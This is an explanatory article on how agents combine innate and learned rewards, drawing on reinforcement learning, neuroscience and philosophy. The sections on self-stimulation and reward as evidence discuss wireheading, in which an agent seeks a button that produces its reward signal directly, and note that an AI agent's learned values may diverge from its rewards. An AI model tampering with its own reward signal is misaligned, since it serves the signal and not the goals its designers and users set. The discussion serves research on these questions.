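# Combining innate and learned rewards in a single learning agent

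## Reward, value and why agents have several sources of reward

A learning agent is anything that changes its behavior based on the results of its earlier actions, such as a rat, a child or some chess programs. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists describe much of this learning in terms of reward. The agent tries something, the result is good or bad to some degree, and the agent becomes more or less likely to try it again. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that develops rules for such learning.

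An agent's rewards can be innate or learned. People find sugar pleasant and burns painful without having to learn to, and a chess program starts with a score for winning that its programmer wrote. By contrast, people learn to want banknotes, and adults will work all day for them. Adults respond to both kinds of reward at once, and researchers disagree about how learned rewards get their value from innate ones.

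### Reward and value

A reward is a number that an agent receives at a given moment, positive if the outcome is good and negative if it is bad. The reward function assigns this number to each outcome. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) gives the example of a person in a kitchen who likes chocolate. The person's reward function assigns 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate bar. The person also believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9.

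The fridge has a reward of 0, but it is still worth opening because its value is about 9. Value is the total future reward that an agent expects from a situation. Rigoli uses the difference between reward and value to separate ends from means. An outcome with its own reward is an end, wanted for itself, while the fridge is only a means.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 9 to the total if it arrives after one step, 8.1 after two steps and about 3.5 after ten.

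Psychologists often use "reward" to mean an object, such as chocolate. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis prefer "reward signal" for the number an agent learns from, since the agent can generate that number when no such object is present.

### Learning values from prediction errors

An agent seldom knows the value of a situation at the outset. It starts with a guess and corrects the guess after every step, by a rule of this form:

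V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has just moved from situation s to situation s′, receiving reward r on the way. V(s) is its estimate of the value of s, and the arrow means "replace the old estimate with what follows". The term γV(s′) is the estimated value of the new situation, discounted by one step. The sum r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the value of s, and it is better informed because it includes a step of real experience. The prediction error is this second estimate minus the old one, the difference between what the agent found and what it expected. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

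Suppose the person in the kitchen estimates the kitchen's value at 4, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. They open the fridge and find chocolate, which puts them in a situation with a value of 10. They haven't eaten anything yet, so the reward is 0 and the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The prediction error is +5, and the kitchen's value rises from 4 to 4.5. If the fridge had been empty and the person expected no later reward, the error would have been −4 and the value would have dropped to 3.6. If the chocolate is there nine times in ten, the estimate will rise over many visits to about 8.1 and then fluctuate around it.

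The error of +5 came before the first bite because an unexpected rise in predicted future reward is enough to produce an error. Since V(s′) is itself an estimate, value can pass backwards along a whole chain of events. Barto and colleagues use a closely related rule called Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each situation and otherwise corrects its estimates in the same way.

There is good evidence that brains do something similar. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the link between reinforcement learning and the brain's reward circuits as one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience. Neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine change their firing when a reward comes unexpectedly or when an expected one does not come, as a prediction error should.

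### Innate or learned, intrinsic or extrinsic

An innate reward is one that evolution or a designer fixed before the agent began learning. A learned reward comes from an outcome that was neutral at first but became rewarding through experience. Textbooks often call these primary and secondary rewards.

This distinction is easily confused with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own states, such as how new a sight is to it. Barto and colleagues reject two ways of separating intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Extrinsic rewards cannot be defined as those that come from outside the agent, because every reward signal arises inside it. The reward from a meal depends on how full the eater is as well as on the food, and a reward for curiosity depends on an outside event as well as on the agent's ability to predict it. Intrinsic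 rewards also cannot be defined as those an agent learns by association with food and the like, because children explore very soon after birth, before exploration can have led to food often enough for them to learn the connection. The pleasure of exploring therefore seems both intrinsic and innate.

Machines can have such rewards too. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a form of artificial curiosity in which an agent is rewarded whenever its predictions improve. The reward is for improvement rather than accuracy because an agent facing a blank wall could make accurate predictions without learning anything. The programmer writes this reward in advance, so it is innate in the relevant sense, and the agent computes it from its own record of errors.

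Intrinsic rewards can also be learned. A songbird memorises its tutor's song and then practises against the memory. Mineault and colleagues describe dopamine neurons in these birds that fire in bursts when the bird's own song sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. The bird makes this comparison internally, using a standard it learned from its tutor. This fits poorly with Barto and colleagues' proposal that all intrinsic rewards are innate, but their suggestion that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree still holds up reasonably well. On their account, eating bears directly on survival and reproduction, while play bears on them less directly.

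### Why animals have many innate rewards

An animal whose only innate reward was for reproducing would learn very little, even though reproduction determines which genes persist. Reproduction comes late in life, if at all, and the reward would carry no information about which of the animal's many earlier actions helped.

Barto and colleagues show the problem in a small simulation. An agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats on the step right after opening the box. The agent's fitness, standing in for reproductive success, is the number of times it eats. They tested 54,000 reward functions and recorded how often an agent learning from each one ate over its life. In one version of the simulation, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps.

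The best reward functions rewarded more than eating. In the version where food appeared late, a hungry agent received −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. That small difference made it play with the boxes throughout the half of its life without food, so it already knew how to open them when food appeared. It ate more than any agent whose rewards depended on hunger alone. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but at the expense of eating. The simulation is only a demonstration, since the experimenters chose a world in which opening boxes leads to food and let the reward depend on the state of the boxes. Still, it shows how selection for a single outcome, in this case eating, can favour innate rewards for several things.

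There is a plainer reason as well. Water does nothing for hunger, and neither food nor water keeps a hand out of the fire. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, estimates that there may be on the order of 100 innate rewards and punishments, each with its own genes. These are some from his list:

| Kind | Rewarding | Punishing |
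|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs and injury | Sweet taste when short of energy; salt when short of salt; umami, a sign of protein; sleep | Pain; bitter taste, a sign of poison; the smell of decay |
| Mating and family | Courtship and sex; attachment between parent and infant | An infant's crying, for its parents |
| Social contact | Touch; grooming; a smile; acceptance by a group; favours that others return | A threatening face; favours that others fail to return |
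| Curiosity and skill | Novelty; play; control over one's actions; solving an intellectual problem | |

The list is one theorist's, and the estimate of 100 is rough. Some entries rest on a guess about how the reward might have been useful, and Rolls puts a question mark against a few. Rigoli is more cautious. He finds general agreement on food, water, sexual partners and pain. Psychologists have proposed many other innate motives, including those in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which has self-actualization at the top, and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's trio of competence, relatedness and autonomy. Rigoli thinks the evidence supports adding at least social contact and curiosity to the bodily needs.

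Very young children in every culture studied help others without prompting and seek bonding, shared attention and joint activity with adults. Very young children also pursue what is new or surprising even when they gain nothing else from it. These behaviors are evidence that social contact and curiosity are sources of reward.

The case for innate curiosity is stronger than the case for innate sociability, because exploration begins so early. In every culture, infants get milk and warmth from the adults whose company they seek, so early learning could in principle explain some of their sociability, though that learning would have to be remarkably uniform. Work on animals also points towards an innate basis for sociability. Mineault and colleagues report that researchers have begun to trace areas of the mouse brain that regulate social needs, much as other areas regulate hunger.

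### Reward as a fall in bodily need

For bodily needs there is a precise proposal about where the numbers come from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revive an idea of the psychologist Clark Hull, who held in the 1940s that reward consists in the reduction of a need. They describe the body by a list of variables that it regulates, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point, its ideal level. The drive, D, is the distance of the body's present state from the set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which D falls:

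r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the present state of the body and K is the change that the outcome makes to it. The general formula for D contains two adjustable exponents. When both equal 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. For a body with just two variables, energy and water, both with a set point of 100, that gives

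D = √[(100 − energy)² + (100 − water)²]

For example, an animal with energy at 40 and water at 90 is very hungry and slightly thirsty. Its drive is √(60² + 10²), or about 60.8. A meal adds 20 to energy and a drink adds 10 to water.

| Energy and water before | Outcome | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 90 | Meal | 60.8 | 41.2 | 19.6 |
| 40 and 90 | Drink | 60.8 | 60.0 | 0.8 |
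| 90 and 90 | Drink | 14.1 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 90 and 90 | Meal | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

An equally thirsty animal gets five times as much reward from the same drink once its hunger has mostly gone. A large need therefore lowers the reward from anything that serves a different need, so in effect the weights on food and water change with the state of the body. Animals do behave like this. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

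The last row shows the opposite limit, where a meal that raises energy from 90 to 110 leaves the animal exactly as far from its set point as before and so gives no reward. With both variables already at 100, a further drink would give a reward of −10. Older models, which multiplied meal size by degree of hunger, had no such turning point. Experimenters can test the prediction that too large a meal becomes punishing.

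Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent which maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as it can. Along any route back to the set point, the sum of discounted rewards equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the sum of discounted drives on the way. The starting drive is the same for every route, so the route with the smallest discounted sum of drives gives the most reward. The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the second term vanishes, and an animal that starved for a week before eating enough to recover would collect as much reward as one that ate straight away. They take this to explain why animals discount the future.

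Hull's theory could not easily explain why food injected into a vein reduces need without being rewarding. A 1969 experiment found something similar for water. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a key for water by mouth, and then a second key replaced the first. Animals that still received water by mouth learned to peck the new key, while those that received it directly into the stomach never did. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much need will fall, and that this estimate determines the reward. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories. The proposal is plausible, but it weakens the link between reward and bodily health, because the proof of stability now holds only if the estimates are unbiased.

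Behaviour also does not adjust immediately when the body's needs change. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full and disconnected the lever from the food supply. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones because they had only ever eaten this food while hungry, and their learned estimate of the value of pressing did not yet reflect that they were full. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials.

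The model has limits. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies it to the craving for salt, notes that it remains unclear how to observe the drive function in a brain. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that such theories leave the origin of the set points to evolution. Keramati and Gutkin say that the model covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them. They leave social rewards and novelty for later work, and suppose that money gets its value through learning.

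### A scientist and three accounts of her pleasure

A scientist who works for pay may also be pleased when an experiment succeeds. The success does not feed her or change her salary that month. Some of her pleasure may be innate, since solving an intellectual problem is on the list Rolls compiled. But evolution is unlikely to have supplied a reward for a particular reading on a particular instrument, so her pleasure in that result presumably depends on her past experience. According to Mineault and colleagues, how learned rewards develop out of innate ones is an open question. There are three competing accounts of the scientist's case.

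The first is that only innate rewards are truly rewards, and her pleasure is a prediction error, because the success has raised her estimate of the food, comfort, esteem and discovery still to come.

The second is that success has come with pay and praise so often that it has become a reward in itself, and would please her even if it led to nothing else.

The third extends the idea of a set point from the body to the goals a person adopts. On this view, success is rewarding because it brings her closer to a current goal, and it would stop being rewarding if she gave that goal up.

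## The view that all reward is innate and the rest is prediction

On the first account of the scientist's pleasure, her reward function was complete before she learned anything. It covers food, warmth, company and perhaps solving puzzles, but not banknotes or instrument readings. She wants those because she has learned that they lead to things it does cover. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), calls this position nativism and finds it implicit in much of neuroscience. One of his examples is a $20 bill, which on this view is valuable only because people expect it to bring innate rewards.

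*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues, gives the clearest statement of the view. It matches the parts of a reinforcement learning program to the parts of an animal's motivation. The reward r corresponds to primary, or innate, reward, and the value function, meaning the agent's full set of value estimates, corresponds to secondary, or learned, reward. Money therefore has a high value estimate, which is a forecast that experience can revise, but does not appear in the reward function.

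An agent can still learn from a forecast, because a rise in expected reward produces a prediction error before any reward arrives, as with the chocolate in the fridge. Money can therefore shape behaviour without being part of the reward function.

Hull's theory of need reduction had the same two layers. Some drives came from bodily needs, and everything else an animal wanted had become rewarding by predicting relief from one of those needs. Psychologists abandoned this version in large part because of curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned reward fades unless it is often paired with an innate one, but the appeal of exploring does not, so Hull's followers could not explain it by saying that exploring had led to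 food in the past.

Innate curiosity is consistent with the innate-only view, which doesn't limit innate rewards to bodily needs. If curiosity is innate, whatever predicts a discovery gains value in the same way as whatever predicts food.

### From a meal back to an experiment

Suppose a scientist's experiment succeeds, the success earns her pay, and she buys a meal with the pay. Only the meal gives a reward, which is 1, and the episode ends there. All values start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

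In the first episode, the step from success to pay brings no reward, and pay still has a value of 0, so the prediction error is 0 and the value of success stays at 0. The step from pay to the meal brings an unexpected reward of 1, so the error is 1. She corrects half of it, which raises the value of pay to 0.5.

In the second episode, success leads to pay, which already has a value of 0.5. The error at success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of success rises by half of that, to 0.225. The value of pay rises by half of the remaining gap, to 0.75. In the third episode, the error at success is again 0.45, since 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45.

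| After episode | Value of pay | Value of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.890 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9 |

The estimated value of success rises later than that of pay because it can rise only after pay has gained value. It also levels off lower because success is one step further from the meal.

We can locate her pleasure in this chain by adding an earlier situation, a morning at the laboratory bench. If one morning in three ends in success and the others lead nowhere, then once the values have settled, a morning is worth ⅓ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27. A success raises her expectations from 0.27 to 0.81, an error of +0.54, and a failure gives an error of −0.27. On the innate-only view, the +0.54 is what she feels when the experiment works. If every morning ended in success, a morning would be worth 0.81 and success would produce no error,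 which fits the common experience that routine successes please less than hard-won ones.

Learned values can also be unlearned. If money stopped buying food, the value of pay would fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three episodes. The value of success would stay at 0.9 in the first episode, because pay still had its old value when the scientist updated success, and would then fall to 0.675 and 0.45. The fading of learned rewards counted against Hull on curiosity, but it is what the view predicts for money. The view also predicts that the scientist would go on enjoying success for a while after her pay had become worthless, so that enjoyment is poor evidence that success has become an end in itself.

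The same mechanism can produce behaviour that looks like foresight. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) give each situation a genetically determined value u and a learned value w. After each step, the previous situation's w moves towards the sum of u and w for the next situation. This is the rule in the worked chain, but without the discount.

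In one simulation, Enquist and colleagues gave a simulated animal a choice between taking a food reward worth 1 at once and waiting for one worth 5. At first it waited only occasionally, by chance. When it did, it got the larger reward, and the situation just before that reward gained value. Reaching that situation then strengthened waiting, and the animal gradually stopped taking the small reward. The researchers conclude that this kind of learning, helped by some inborn predispositions, may account for efficient behaviour in most or all non-human animals.

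They also describe a dog that has often heard a click before food and comes to find the click rewarding in itself. "Rewarding in itself" fits the rival account, on which learned rewards become ends, but the equations fit both accounts, since w strengthens behaviour in the same way whether we read it as a forecast or as a new reward. One way to tell the accounts apart is a devaluation test, in which researchers spoil the food and then check whether animals still work for the cue. Rigoli takes the results of these tests to favour the rival account.

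### A small part that rewards and a large part that learns

On the innate-only view, the brain would need one part to issue innate rewards and another to predict them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) that the human brain has this structure. His Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connection strengths start out random, so its first outputs are useless to the animal, but they improve with experience. His Steering Subsystem makes up less than 10% of the brain and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains specific evolved routines, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem.

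Byrnes uses this division to explain why squirrels and people learn such different things even though their brains learn in broadly similar ways. In his deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem gives a reward for burying nuts in autumn, and a person's gives one for high social status. Similarly, one learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward and the data.

His best argument concerns what a genome can specify. Mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their view, which often means that a bird is diving at them. The genome cannot attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from scratch and no one can predict which neurons will come to represent a diving bird. The reaction has to use a separate, cruder visual system in the brainstem. By the same reasoning, the steering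 part cannot recognise debt or popularity unless it receives a signal from the learning part. A wish to get out of debt therefore has to come from both innate drives and learned ideas.

The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a newer mammalian brain sits on top of an older reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that evolutionary account, pointing out that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts and that even fruit flies appear to have a counterpart of the learning part.

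In a companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that people can get a reward just by thinking, which complicates the case of the scientist. Someone who realises that a remark made an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, although nothing outside them has changed. He proposes that predictors in the learning part feed the reward system, so a reward that first came from an admiring friend in the room can later come from the thought of that friend. He calls this approval reward and identifies it with pride.

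If he is right, the scientist alone in her laboratory may get more than a prediction error when the experiment works. She may imagine how colleagues she admires would react, and that thought would trigger an innate social reward. This makes the innate-only view more believable, but it also brings it closer to the view that some rewards are learned. A success that reliably triggers an innate reward through a learned association is hard to distinguish from a success that has become rewarding in itself.

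Cell biology offers some support for the two-part division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases that classify cells across the whole mouse brain by their active genes. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety of cell types. The cortex has a huge number of neurons but, like the striatum and cerebellum, consists largely of the same few modules repeated many times.

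Chen and Macosko explain this by what each part does. A general learning algorithm can grow by adding copies of the same unit, as engineers do when they enlarge an artificial neural network, so the number of cell types rises more slowly than the number of neurons. Innate drives and reflexes each need their own circuits, so in the steering regions the number of cell types rises faster than the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko treat these regions as the animal's reward function, and cite experiments in which stimulating groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness. In people, stimulating the same deep regions has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity.

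This review article had not yet been peer-reviewed when it appeared, and it borrows the names of the two subsystems, so it is not an independent discovery of the division. The cell counts also don't establish the conclusion about reward, because many of the bespoke circuits run reflexes. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's own examples, needs dozens of muscles to contract in order and has little to do with reward. The variety of cells is good evidence that evolution specified a great deal in these regions, but it does not rule out that experience adds further rewards elsewhere.

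### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

The discussion so far concerns what agents want, and Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) add a claim about what agents can do. In *Reward is enough*, they propose that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that researchers study as part of intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. They oppose the view that each ability needs its own objective.

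Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that acts only to minimise hunger. To succeed, it needs memory to find the nuts it has hidden and social intelligence to bluff about where they are, so that other animals do not steal them. In their view, these abilities all serve that one goal. The hypothesis would mean that the scientist's skill in the laboratory, as well as her wish to succeed there, could have developed from a few simple rewards in a complex enough world.

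Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complains that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much and comes with no specific evidence beyond its consistency with known solutions. The complaint is fair when applied to the squirrel example. One can describe almost any useful ability as serving hunger after the fact, but the description does not show that a hungry learner would acquire it.

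The box simulation by Barto, Singh and Lewis is more direct evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion, because rewards that depended on hunger alone did not produce the best-fed agents. With unlimited time, the simpler reward might have been enough. But an animal has only one lifetime to learn, so nobody can test the hypothesis until "enough" is defined with a time limit.

Rewards also don't determine how the agent divides up the world. The worked chain assumed that the scientist already sorts her life into successes, paydays and meals. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that such divisions can themselves express values. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She no longer values keeping the two apart, but she ends up with different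 lunches than if she had asked, say, whether to have something spicy. A list of Masha's rewards and value estimates would leave this out, so Aronowitz considers any theory that identifies values with rewards or their predictions incomplete.

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup raise the related concern that the view of learning as pure reward maximisation depends on the Markov assumption, which holds that the agent's present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Agents that run on deep neural networks construct their own states and may never satisfy this assumption. The paper's keywords include "reward-is-not-enough", and Precup was also an author of the 2021 paper behind the "reward is enough" hypothesis.

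### Science and love as mere means

If all reward is innate, a mathematician works on Goldbach's conjecture as a way to get food, esteem or the pleasure of solving puzzles, and a parent cares for a child as a way to get smiles and embraces. But many people would say that they want the proof, or the child's happiness, for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx considers this a serious problem for nativism. Critics have long raised the same problem against psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure.

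Adding to the list of innate rewards answers part of the objection. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives, so love need not be a roundabout way of getting food. But the list cannot include the specific things people come to care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture or a particular child. An innate drive to bond explains why parents become attached to someone, but on the innate-only view their attachment to that particular child is still a learned route to whatever signals the drive supplies.

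A defender can also distinguish a desire's origin from its object. In the abstract of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. This is a claim about origin, and a desire could come from innate rewards without being a desire for them, just as people get their accents from the speech around them without always talking about the place the accent comes from.

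The claim about origins is much easier to defend, and it doesn't treat science or love as merely a means to innate reward. But it no longer sets the innate-only view apart, because people who think learned rewards become ends in themselves also agree that those rewards began with innate ones. To disagree with them, a defender of the innate-only view has to say that if success stopped leading to any innate reward, the scientist would stop caring about it once her estimates had adjusted.

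### The self-stimulation objection

If an agent wants the reward signal, it ought to want a button that produces the signal directly. Researchers call this wireheading, after studies that used electrodes in the brain. When γ is 0.9, a button that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, while a successful experiment is worth 0.9.

The prediction has some support. Singh and colleagues note that animals will work enthusiastically for electrical brain stimulation even when they are not in a state of need. De Font-Reaulx mentions a similar behaviour in people, compulsive scrolling through bad news. But he points out that people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it when they reflect, which would make no sense if the reward signal were all they wanted.

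Byrnes explains some of this resistance as the result of planning with learned value estimates. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would produce a large reward, but their learned estimates rate taking it as bad. Some people who are already dependent take disulfiram against alcohol or naltrexone against opioids, which in his terms amounts to editing their own reward function to agree with their values. Byrnes raises the case mainly to warn designers of AI agents that an agent's learned values may diverge from its rewards in the same way.

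An agent that learns from reward need not pursue reward itself. If it has never pressed the button, its estimate for the button may be 0 or lower, and it will walk past. But it avoids the button only while that estimate is wrong. If it pressed the button once out of curiosity, its estimate would begin to climb towards 10, and under the learning rule this would count as a correction. On the innate-only view, the person who refuses the drug is mistaken about its value, though most people would say the addict is mistaken.

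### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx tries to meet both objections by denying an assumption they share. In the standard theory, the reward signal both corrects the agent's value estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. Correcting estimates calls for something simple and inborn, while the thing maximised should be something a person could sensibly care about. He proposes that the agent is trying to maximise a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that innate signals serve only as evidence about it, used to correct the agent's estimates.

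He compares tasting sweetness to seeing. When someone looks at a tree, the pattern of light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, not the light. In the same way, sweetness could raise a person's estimate of how good a food is without being what they want from it.

The formal model adds one element to the standard theory. A hidden parameter, θ, determines the basic value uθ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, such as a sweet taste, and the probability of that observation depends on θ. The agent holds a degree of belief in each possible θ and updates it by Bayes' rule:

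new belief in θ ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The agent then rescales its beliefs so that they add up to 1. It estimates a situation's value by averaging the values under each θ, weighted by its belief in that θ.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. Invented numbers can illustrate how the model handles this. Suppose the person thinks the doughnut is either good for them (+1) or bad (−1), and starts with equal belief in both. A sweet taste is twice as likely if the doughnut is good, so after one bite, their belief that it is good rises to ⅔ and its estimated value to about +0.33. A label reading 600 calories is four times as likely if the doughnut is bad, so after they read it, the belief falls to ⅓ and the estimate to about −0.33. Their desire has gone from positive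 to negative without any new reward or punishment. Under the standard theory's simple learning rule, the person would first have had to suffer for eating the doughnut.

The model also addresses the self-stimulation objection. If the agent knows that a button causes the signal, the signal is equally likely whatever θ is. Updating then multiplies the probability of every θ by the same factor, so after rescaling the agent's beliefs are unchanged. The agent learns nothing about basic value from pressing the button and gains no reason to press it again. De Font-Reaulx compares the signal to an optical illusion that people can discount once they know its source. He expects that an AI system that reasoned this way would have no motive to manufacture its own rewards.

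But knowing what causes the signal often does not stop the behavior. The rats with electrodes may not have known, but people with addictions usually do, and many continue. This suggests that brains rely at least partly on a cruder procedure than Bayes' rule.

The cruder procedure can also work. The agent can put the observation o where the reward used to be in the ordinary learning rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

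According to de Font-Reaulx, the estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is right on average, meaning that the expected value of o at every step equals the basic value of that step. For example, if a meal has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the errors cancel over many meals. The agent must also keep a separate estimate for each situation, visit each situation often, and gradually reduce its learning rate so that the noise dies down. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is always exactly right, as de Font-Reaulx noted in an earlier forum comment under the name paul dfr.

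The estimate of basic value goes wrong when the signal is consistently too high or too low. Suppose basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness. A sugary drink might have a basic value of −0.2 but produce a signal of 1. The estimate then moves towards 1, and further experience makes the agent more confident of the wrong answer. Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily need has the same weakness when taste is a biased signal.

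Biased signals are probably common. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the plants' growth. People have inherited drives for calorie-rich food, rest and social approval, but now live among processed sugar, sedentary entertainment and social media.

A Bayesian agent could escape the sugar problem if it had considered that sweetness might mislead and had other evidence to check sweetness against. The calorie label provided such evidence about the doughnut. But a label is evidence only to a person who already connects calories with harm, and on this theory all evidence about basic value must start with innate signals. Other innate signals, such as nausea or breathlessness on the stairs, would therefore have to expose the error. If every innate signal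 were wrong in the same direction, the agent could not discover the error by reasoning.

According to the forum comment, an agent that doubts whether its signals are accurate has reason to avoid irreversible actions, because later evidence may show that what it wanted was not worth having. An agent that maximises the signal itself does not have this reason.

### What the hidden quantity could be

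De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that this commits him to objective values in the world. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and says that we can explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing is holy. He treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question.

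However, his other answers depend on how that question is answered. A signal can be right on average only if the thing it signals exists. Sugar misleads because the example stipulates that healthy eating is the true basic value, and the button misleads only if the agent wanted something other than the signal. If Kurt's holiness corresponds to nothing, there is no fact about which of his experiences are good evidence of it, and the convergence proof does not apply to him.

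One candidate is adaptive value, or what helps an animal survive and reproduce. In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues that the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience represents adaptive value, against the theory that it is a kind of command ("more of this!"). Adaptive value would explain why sugar's pleasant taste now misleads people. It would also imply that a scientist who gives up having children for her research has probably misjudged what she is pursuing. People who object to treating science as a means to food are unlikely to prefer this view.

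Another candidate is the person's own values. An earlier forum post, *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought*, argues that people discover these gradually through what they find rewarding. A reader objected that someone who tries escamoles (ant larvae) for the first time and enjoys them learns what escamoles are like, not that they had liked them all along. Similarly, the reader thought that someone who values something when young and later turns away from it has changed their values.

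A reader of a related post, *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, described a sadist who would enjoy hurting people but disapproves of it and never does it. Under the model, the sadist's pleasure can count as misleading evidence, but only on the basis of some other signal, such as sympathy. There must then be a reason to trust sympathy over the pleasure.

Chen and Macosko note that puberty alters the strength of innate drives, so a fifteen-year-old receives different rewards from a ten-year-old when with the same people. De Font-Reaulx holds that basic value never changes, so he would have to say that the teenager has new evidence about something the child was already seeking. It seems more natural to say that the teenager wants something new. An agent observes only its signals, so it cannot learn from its own experience which description is correct.

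## The view that learned rewards become ends in themselves

On the second account of the scientist's pleasure, her career has added successful experiments to the innate rewards in her reward function. Rigoli gives the most detailed version of this view, arguing that learning changes what people want as well as what they know about how to get it. For example, someone might come to want banknotes even when there is nothing to buy.

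An outcome can be both an end and a means. For example, a person may run both for enjoyment and to stay healthy. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it blurs the difference between ends and means. A volunteer in a psychology experiment may have the goal of reading words aloud, as instructed, but care only about feeling capable or pleasing the experimenter.

### From cached value to reward

The basic evidence comes from experiments on rats. A rat repeatedly sees a light just before it gets food. Later it finds a lever that turns on the light but brings no food, and it presses the lever again and again. Psychologists call this effect conditioned reinforcement.

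Rigoli explains this in two steps. While the light is paired with food, it gains a cached value, a stored estimate of worth that the rat can use without working out its basis again. When the rat later chooses what to do, this cached value replaces the 0 that the light previously had in the rat's reward function.

He pictures choice as a search through a tree of possible actions. The agent imagines where each action would lead and adds up the rewards that its reward function assigns to the outcomes. If the person in the kitchen had found chocolate in the fridge often enough, the fridge might acquire a reward of 2, and the person would have some reason to open it even when they knew it was empty. When there was chocolate inside, they would add the 2 to the chocolate's 10, counting part of the chocolate's reward twice.

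For the growth of cached value, Rigoli uses a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α[R(t) − V(t)]

V(t) is the value of the cue on trial t, and R(t) is the innate reward or punishment that comes with it. As before, the rule corrects a fraction α of the prediction error. If α is 0.3 and food is worth 1, the light's value rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 over three trials and reaches 0.97 after ten. If food follows only half the time, the value eventually fluctuates around 0.5.

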